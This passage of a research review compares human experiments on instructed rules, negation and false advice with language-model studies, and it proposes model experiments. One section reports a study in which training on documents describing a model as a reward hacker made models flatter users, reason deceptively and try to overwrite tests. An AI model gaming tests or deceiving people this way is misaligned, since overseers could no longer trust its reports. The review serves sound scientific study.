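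When asked afterwards, people recognised the forbidden positions well above chance, although they had spent the block avoiding them. This suggests they had not simply replaced "not left" with "right". They recognised the positions of green nouns better in the first and third experiments. In those experiments, people who better recognised red nouns they had never had to respond to tended to be slower to carry out the other red rules, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5. The samples were small for this kind of analysis, but the correlation fits the idea that remembering the forbidden response gets in the way.

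Baumann and Ruge also cite recordings of brain activity that support this idea. When people saw the command "not right", their motor cortex first showed weak preparation for the right-hand response and then preparation for the correct one. The word "not" therefore seems to act on a response that the rest of the sentence has already begun to activate.

People can still partly prepare to follow a negated instruction. In the second experiment, the nouns were white during the instructions, and their colour appeared only when people had to respond. The disadvantage for red nouns was larger than in the first experiment. Knowing about the "not" beforehand, as people did in the first experiment, may have let them prepare one of the permitted keys. Or it may have kept them from preparing to press the forbidden key, while people in the second experiment sometimes had to undo that preparation. The results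 fit both explanations.

### Why banning a word is different

Language models often receive negative instructions such as "do not use the word *delicious*". Such a ban differs from the rule about a red noun because the rest of the request already specifies what to write. At almost every point in a restaurant review, thousands of other words are acceptable, and the model only has to make one word unlikely. That may be why bans on words held up well when Mittal gave models a second task.

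Such a ban can also fail because it puts the forbidden word into the prompt, which may make that word more likely, and because a long answer gives the model many chances to use it. If a model had a 1 in 10,000 chance of using the word at each word it wrote, it would break the ban in about 10% of 1,000-word answers.

The rule "If you see P, do not respond" is different again because it specifies exactly what to do, which is to withhold a response. Baumann and Ruge report that Liefooghe and another team found that such rules strongly influenced a competing task, even though people had never applied the rules.

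The tasks that Farajidizaji and Raina used are the closest cases to a red noun in the earlier model experiments. "Choose a wrong answer" rules out one option and leaves several, while "report the opposite sentiment" leaves only one. Both instructions also go against a strong habit of answering correctly, so these tasks cannot show how much of the difficulty comes from the negation.

Arbitrary pairings would separate the two. A prompt could say that the possible answers are "left", "middle" and "right", then add one of two rules: "when you see dax, do not answer left" or "when you see dax, answer middle or right". Both permit the same answers. For each rule, researchers would compute how strongly the model still favours the forbidden answer:

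pull of the forbidden answer = log p(left) − log [p(middle) + p(right)]

Suppose the model gives "left" a probability of 0.10 under the first rule and 0.02 under the second, and divides the rest between the permitted answers. The pull is then about −2.2 under the first rule and −3.9 under the second, so the negative wording raises the pull by 1.7, even though the model would nearly always answer correctly. As in the earlier test with dax, a prompt that mentions dax and "left" together without a rule would help to show how much of this difference comes from the words alone. Researchers could also add four correctly answered items to see whether the difference persists, as it did in people.

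### Rules that spread beyond their context

Most instructions apply only under certain conditions, but knowing the conditions does not stop a rule from interfering elsewhere, as the font task showed.

Braem, Liefooghe and colleagues (2017), in *There Are Limits to the Effects of Task Instructions*, tested whether a rule interferes less outside the context it is meant for. For example, a rule meant only for words at the top of the screen might interfere less when words appear at the bottom. People used newly instructed rules correctly when told the context, but the rules automatically interfered just as much outside it. The interference became specific to the context only after people had practised.

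Liefooghe and Verbruggen looked for the reason in what people prepare. A person who reads "if CART, press left when the word is green" might prepare two links. A stimulus-response link connects CART to the left key. The other, which they called a stimulus-task link, connects CART to the pending task, so that seeing the word brings that task to mind.

The two links should slow people down in different ways. A link to the left key should produce a congruency effect. A link to the waiting task should slow people down whichever key the font requires, because CART would call up the wrong task. To measure this, the researchers added a third item, such as BIRD, that could appear in the font task but never in the waiting task. The cost of the stimulus-task link is:

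cost = average response time for CART and BIKE − response time for BIRD

Four experiments with 159 people in the final samples clearly showed the link to the key. People were 12 to 24 milliseconds slower when the waiting rule pointed to the wrong key than when it pointed to the right one, and response times for the third item fell in between. But the stimulus-task link never slowed responses by more than about 2 milliseconds, and the uncertainty ranges exclude a slowdown much above 8 milliseconds.

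Liefooghe and Verbruggen tried to make the difference between the items more obvious by putting the items for the font task on a separate screen, and later by replacing BIRD with strings of consonants such as FKLP. Neither change led to worse performance. People therefore seem to prepare what to do without preparing when to do it, although they need both to perform correctly. The researchers call this puzzling. They suggest that people may store the condition as part of their overall description of the task and use it only when they need to act.

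Earlier studies by Waszak, Brass and their co-workers found the reverse. Participants switched between judging colours and judging shapes, and never had to use some of the rules they had read. Items covered by those unused rules slowed people down in general, as a link between stimulus and task would, but did not make them favour one key over another. Participants had eight rules and had to switch tasks often and unpredictably, so it helped to identify the task first. In the font experiments, they had two rules and one switch per run, always in the same direction. Most likely, people prepare whichever part of an instruction they expect to need quickly. They can leave out its limits when the situation makes those easy to work out later.

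### Information about the wrong year or place

Language models can also recognise a limit without respecting it. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *MISLEADQA*, using information rather than commands. A question might ask for California's minimum wage on January 1, 2015, while a passage in the prompt gives the correct figure for January 1, 2016. The passage is true but out of scope because it covers a different date. The model chooses between five options, including the 2016 figure and "insufficient information".

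The researchers tested six open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, which answered without reasoning first. For each model, they looked at questions it had answered correctly without a passage. After reading the out-of-scope passage, the models switched to its figure 29% of the time. OLMo-2-13B did so 73% of the time, and the other five averaged 21%. A false passage, which gave the wrong figure for the right date, misled the six models 75% of the time.

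In separate prompts, the researchers asked the models whether each passage applied to the question. The models rejected the out-of-scope passages only 62% of the time, even though the passages explicitly stated their date, place or subject. The models still chose the misleading figure on 20% of the questions where they had rejected the passage, compared with 66% where they had judged that it applied. The 20% again depends heavily on OLMo-2-13B, as the other models each had rates between 7% and 19%.

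Recognising the mismatch went with a much lower error rate but did not guarantee a correct answer. The models judged the mismatch and answered the question in separate prompts, so they may not have detected the mismatch while answering. In contrast, a person who responds correctly to the font is applying the limit on the rule while the rule, held ready for later, still slows them down.

Another difference from the human experiments is that a passage about 2016 does not tell the model to do anything, and the original prompt did not say how to use it. MisleadQA is therefore at most a loose behavioural counterpart of the findings on instructed rules. It also poses a different problem from the stray, command-like remarks that Su and colleagues hid in reference texts.

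Adding a passage with the correct figure for 2015 reduced errors from 29% to 1%, almost removing the effect of the passage about 2016. The models could evidently match a date to a question when they had a better passage to choose, but they had more trouble rejecting a passage when they had no alternative. A red noun is difficult for a similar reason, since it rules out one response and leaves the person to find another.

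Wang and colleagues also explicitly instructed the models to use only applicable passages and to choose "insufficient information" if there were none. When the prompt contained only the out-of-scope passage, this halved the error rate, to 15%. But when the prompt contained only the passage with the correct answer, the instruction lowered accuracy from 99% to 91%, probably because the models sometimes declined to answer although they had the information they needed.

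A version with commands would bring the comparison closer to the human experiments. The prompt could tell the model to answer "left" to dax only in messages marked "urgent", then present dax in an ordinary message with a different task. Researchers would measure the loss of margin in the ordinary message and ask in a separate prompt whether the rule applies there. They could then add examples in which the model had used the rule only in urgent messages. If the model correctly reported the limit from the start, but interference outside urgent messages faded as the examples accumulated, the result would resemble the pattern that Braem and colleagues found in people.

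## Being told a rule and learning it by practice or training

In experiments by Braem and colleagues, a new rule interfered outside its proper context until people had practised it. To find out what else practice adds, researchers need to compare rules people have only read with rules they have also used.

### What carrying out a rule adds

Wenke, De Houwer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning through instructions vs. learning through practice*, made this comparison with 25 students. Each of 20 blocks began with four new rules, such as pressing left for E and S and right for H and Q. As in Cohen-Kdoshay and Meiran's experiment, the students responded to the middle symbol and tried to ignore the ones beside it.

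In half of the blocks, all four symbols could appear in the middle or at the sides, so people practised every rule. In the other half, two of the symbols appeared only at the sides, so people had read the rules for them but never applied them. All blocks used this second arrangement for the first four trials. The table shows how much slower people were when the side symbols called for the wrong key.

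| Part of the block | Rules for side symbols only read (ms) | Rules for side symbols also practised (ms) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First four trials (all blocks together) | 27 | – |
| Rest of the first half | 18 | 19 |
| Second half | 4 | 23 |

The effect appeared from the start, so it did not depend on practice, but it lasted only for rules that people used. Over the whole block after the first four trials, it averaged 11 milliseconds for rules people had only read and 21 milliseconds for rules they had practised. Practised rules also caused more errors.

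Part of the difference between the average effects comes from how fast people responded. They were about 50 milliseconds slower in the blocks where they had to use all four rules, and slower responses tend to show larger congruency effects. When Wenke and colleagues matched the speeds by leaving out some of the slowest and fastest trials, the average effects were nearly equal, at 12 and 14 milliseconds. The effect of rules that people had only read still fell from 18 milliseconds in the first half to 6 in the second, while the effect of practised rules did not reliably change.

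Wenke and colleagues think that using a rule strengthens the link between symbol and key. As the links for the middle symbols grow stronger, unused links can no longer compete with them, or may themselves weaken. Another possible explanation is that people stop preparing a rule when its symbol never appears in the middle. The stable interference that Amir and colleagues found in the font task favours this explanation, because people there knew they would still need the unused rules. Practice may therefore matter partly because people learn from it that a rule is worth keeping ready.

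### Categories that are hard to put into words

Practice can also teach people things that an instruction does not. Rosedahl, Serota and Ashby (2021), in *When instructions don't help*, showed 58 students striped discs that varied in the thickness and tilt of the stripes. The students sorted 600 discs into categories A and B, and found out after each one whether they were right. For some students, the categories followed a rule with two cut-offs:

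A if thickness > *a* and tilt > *b*, otherwise B

For the others, the categories depended on a comparison, with thickness and tilt each measured on a suitable scale:

A if thickness > tilt, otherwise B

About half of each group were told the rule before they started, worded as "thick and tilted" for the first rule and "more thick than tilted" for the second. These students also saw a short reminder after every mistake. The table shows accuracy on the last 50 discs and how many students used the right kind of strategy over the last 100. The researchers inferred the strategies by fitting mathematical models to each student's responses.

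| Categories | Told the rule? | Accuracy | Right kind of strategy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two cut-offs | Yes | 82% | 13 of 14 |
| Two cut-offs | No | 65% | 3 of 13 |
| Comparison | Yes | 80% | 12 of 15 |
| Comparison | No | 80% | 14 of 16 |

Instructions helped a great deal with the two cut-offs but made no detectable difference with the comparison. Without instructions, people found the comparison easier to learn. Rosedahl and colleagues suggest that people tend to try rules about a single feature first and rarely think of combining two conditions with "and".

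They explain the results with a theory in which people have two systems for learning categories. One tests rules that a person can state, so an instruction can supply the rule to test. The other gradually links what people see to a response without using a rule, so describing the rule doesn't help it. Other experiments support this division. Delaying feedback by a few seconds impairs learning of the categories that the theory assigns to the gradual system but not of rule-based ones, whereas a demanding second task impairs learning of only the rule-based ones.

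The comparison categories are easy to describe mathematically, though. As Rosedahl and colleagues point out, a robot that could measure thickness and tilt could easily follow the instruction. People have no common unit for the two, so they can't use "more thick than tilted" to classify a particular disc. The experiment therefore shows only that people can't use some accurate descriptions, not that instructions are useless for skills of this kind. It was also small, because the pandemic stopped data collection at little more than half the planned 104 people. The uncertainty range for the benefit of instructions with the comparison categories runs from −0.7 to 0.7 standard deviations, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

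Even with the useful instruction, people still had to learn part of the task by practice, because "thick" does not specify how thick. A simple rule may also get a beginner started on a real skill. Rosedahl and colleagues give the example of a radiologist looking at calcium deposits in a mammogram. A novice can immediately apply the rule that five or more deposits in a cubic centimetre are a reason for further tests. Experts also judge whether the deposits look unusual, which is much harder to put into words.

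### Following advice that experience contradicts

An instruction can also do harm if people keep following it after experience has shown it to be wrong. In 1979, Galizio had people turn a handle to avoid losing money, with labels that told them how often to turn it. They stopped obeying a wrong label when it cost them money. But they kept obeying one that only made them turn the handle more than they needed to, and someone who follows a rule in this way may never do anything that would reveal the mistake.

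Even when people experience the rewards for a task, instructed behaviour can fit those rewards without depending on them. In 1986, Hayes and another team had 55 students press a button in a task that sometimes rewarded rapid pressing and sometimes slow pressing. Some students who received accurate instructions came to press at the right speeds, as did some who worked out the pattern themselves. When the rewards stopped, students who had worked out the pattern adjusted, but those whose performance could have come from the instructions did not.

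The evidence that this persistence is a general feature of human rule-following is weaker than psychologists often assume. In *The rule-based insensitivity effect*, Kissi, Harte and colleagues (2020) reviewed 21 studies of adults in which a rule started out accurate and then became outdated. Only 11 had a comparison group that let the reviewers judge the direction of the effect. In those 11, people who had received a rule tended to stick with the old behaviour more than people who had not, but none of the studies checked that the comparison group was suitable. If people without instructions had never fully learned the old behaviour, for example, they would have had less to unlearn.

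The effect is easier to study when an instruction is false from the start. In *Instructional control of reinforcement learning* (2009), Doll, Jacobs and colleagues had people choose between symbols that were rewarded with different probabilities, and falsely told them that one symbol was the best or the worst. The false information continued to influence their choices even though their experience contradicted it.

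Tardiff, Graves and Thompson-Schill (2018), in *The Role of Frontostriatal Systems in Instructed Reinforcement Learning*, found the same with 103 people. Participants saw each of three pairs of symbols 80 times, chose one symbol each time, and were then told whether the choice was correct. The instructions said that symbol D had "the best chance of being correct", although its partner, C, was correct more often. A statistical model of the results implies that a typical person chose C only about 43% of the time, compared with about 66% for the better symbol in an equally difficult pair that the instructions did not mention. People slowly learned to choose C more often, but in a later test without feedback they were almost five times as likely to choose D as F, which had been correct just as rarely.

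Trusting advice over a few unlucky results is reasonable, especially when the results are partly random, but this doesn't explain why the advice still affects people's choices after dozens of such results. People might learn the wrong value for D, or they might learn roughly the right value and choose D anyway.

Both explanations start from a standard model of learning from reward. A person gives each symbol a value, *Q*, and adjusts it after each result, *r*, which is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss:

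new *Q* = old *Q* + learning rate × (*r* − old *Q*)

Suppose D's value starts at 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.2. A win would raise it to 0.6, and a loss would lower it to 0.4. In the account that Doll and colleagues favoured, advice increases the effect of wins and reduces the effect of losses. If it doubled the learning rate for wins and halved it for losses, a win would raise D to 0.7 and a loss would lower it only to 0.45. Over many trials, the person would come to overrate D.

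In the alternative proposed by Tardiff and colleagues, *Q* develops normally and the advice adds a fixed bonus, *ρ*, when the person chooses:

log [p(D) / p(C)] = [*Q*(D) + *ρ* − *Q*(C)] / *β*

Here *β* measures how random the choices are. If D has a value of 0.3, C has 0.7 and *β* is 0.2, a person without advice would choose D about 12% of the time. A bonus of 0.3 would raise that to 38%, even though the person had learned that C was better.

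Doll and colleagues found that the learning explanation fitted their data best. Tardiff and colleagues found that a new version of the choice explanation, which the earlier study had not tested, fitted theirs best. The preference for D in the final test does not show which explanation is right, because a bonus could also carry over to choices made without feedback. For now, the evidence slightly favours the view that people learn more than their choices show.

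### Giving a language model false advice

Researchers could separate these explanations more cleanly in a language model. A prompt could say that one of two invented symbols is the best, list a series of results for both, and ask the model to choose. A second prompt would give the same results without the advice. People can't provide this comparison, because advice changes which symbols they choose and therefore which results they see. The effect of the advice would be:

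effect of advice = log [p(D) / p(C)] with advice − log [p(D) / p(C)] without advice

If advice works as a fixed bonus, the values cancel and the effect is *ρ*/*β*, or 1.5 in the example above, however many results the prompt contains. If advice distorts learning, the effect should be zero before any results appear and then grow as they accumulate. If advice is treated as evidence and weighed against the results, the effect should be large at first and shrink as results accumulate.

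The advice would have to be a claim about the symbols, not a command to choose D, because a model that keeps following a command may just be doing what the user wants, even if C gives better results. Researchers should also vary whether the advice comes before or after the results, since its position in the prompt could affect its influence.

### Three routes into a language model

Suppose a developer wants a model to answer "left" whenever it sees "dax". The developer can state the rule in the prompt, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. The developer can also train the model, either on many examples in which "left" follows "dax" or on text that says this model answers "left" to "dax" but contains no examples.

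Training on examples is the closest to human practice, because it changes the model gradually through many cases and does not require the rule to be stated. It can also teach things that are hard to describe, such as a writing style. But in ordinary training on examples, the model learns to predict answers that someone else has supplied. Reinforcement learning matches the experiments with discs and symbols better, because the model produces its own answers and training adjusts it according to how well they score.

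Training a model with written principles can combine being told a rule with practising it. In constitutional AI, introduced in 2022, Anthropic had a model use written principles to revise and compare answers, and then trained models on the results. A model trained this way has practised behaviour that fits the principles but may never have trained on the principles themselves. In *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI showed a model the relevant part of a safety policy, had it reason about a request in light of that policy, and then trained it on the reasoning and answer with the policy removed from the prompt. The model learned to recall the policy and apply it, and the training also helped with kinds of requests it had not covered. Because the training combined the words of the rule with many examples of its use, the result doesn't show what effect the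 words would have alone.

### Training on a description alone

In *Taken out of context* (2023), Berglund and colleagues tested whether language models could follow a rule after training only on a description of it. They trained versions of GPT-3 and LLaMA on text about invented chatbots, including one called Pangolin that answers in German, but the text gave no examples of Pangolin's answers. They then asked the models to respond as Pangolin to a question in English, without mentioning German. The models sometimes answered in German, and larger models did better.

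This worked only if the training text described each chatbot in many different ways. A model that sees one sentence repeatedly may learn little more than how to complete it. When many sentences express the same fact in different words, the model has to learn something more general, which it can then use in a prompt unlike any of them. The models in the study are old, so it is better evidence that models can learn this way than of how reliably they do so now.

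In *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to a broader tendency. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend, for example by rewriting the tests that check a program. The researchers used two sets of invented documents, neither of which contained demonstrations. One set described Claude, Anthropic's model, as prone to reward hacking, and the other described it as never doing this.

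After further training that rewarded only the format of their answers, models trained on the first set flattered users more, reasoned more deceptively and occasionally tried to overwrite tests. Models trained on the second set did these things less or showed no change. More realistic further training, which used examples of good answers or rewarded being helpful, harmless and honest, removed the most serious behaviour but left a slight tendency towards reward hacking.

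The order of events resembles the false-advice experiments, in which people received a description and then experience that contradicted it. In both cases, experience reduced the description's influence without removing it. The similarity is only in behaviour. Tardiff and colleagues could test whether their participants had learned the wrong values or were choosing against what they had learned, because the models they fitted make different predictions. The amount of reward hacking that remains after training does not show which of the corresponding possibilities is true of a language model.

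### Where the human distinction breaks down

Training a model on descriptions of a behaviour combines features of practice and instruction that are separate in most of the human experiments. It changes the weights, as practice does, but it supplies words, as an instruction does. Wenke and colleagues could tell a practised rule from one that people had only read by checking whether those people had pressed the key for it. A model trained on a description has had a great deal of practice at predicting sentences about the behaviour but none at the behaviour itself.

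The closest human case is probably an instruction that someone read yesterday and has to follow today. The person has it in long-term memory but has never acted on it, and must recall it at the right moment and prepare to carry it out. The models in the study by Berglund and colleagues had to do something similar when they saw the name Pangolin, but they could not write the rule down before answering. A model that reasons first could recall the rule from its training and write it into its own prompt, where it would serve as a prompted instruction.

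The distinction between the two kinds of category in the disc experiment also differs for models. A text model that receives thickness and tilt as numbers on a common scale is in the same position as the robot, and "A if thickness is greater than tilt" is one of the easiest rules it could be given. The same model might need many examples if it had to judge the discs from images. Whether an instruction can replace practice therefore depends on how the learner receives the stimulus as well as on the rule.

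Researchers could compare the routes by giving the rule about dax to three copies of a model: one through the prompt, one through training on examples and one through training on varied descriptions. They would first adjust the amount of training until all three copies applied the rule equally well. Then they would give each copy the bracket task, in which the word dax is irrelevant, and measure how far the log-probability margin falls when the rule points to the wrong answer. If only the copy trained on examples showed strong interference, practice itself would contribute to the interference. If the copy trained on descriptions showed as much, a change to the weights would be enough to produce it, whether the change came from applying the rule or from reading about it.
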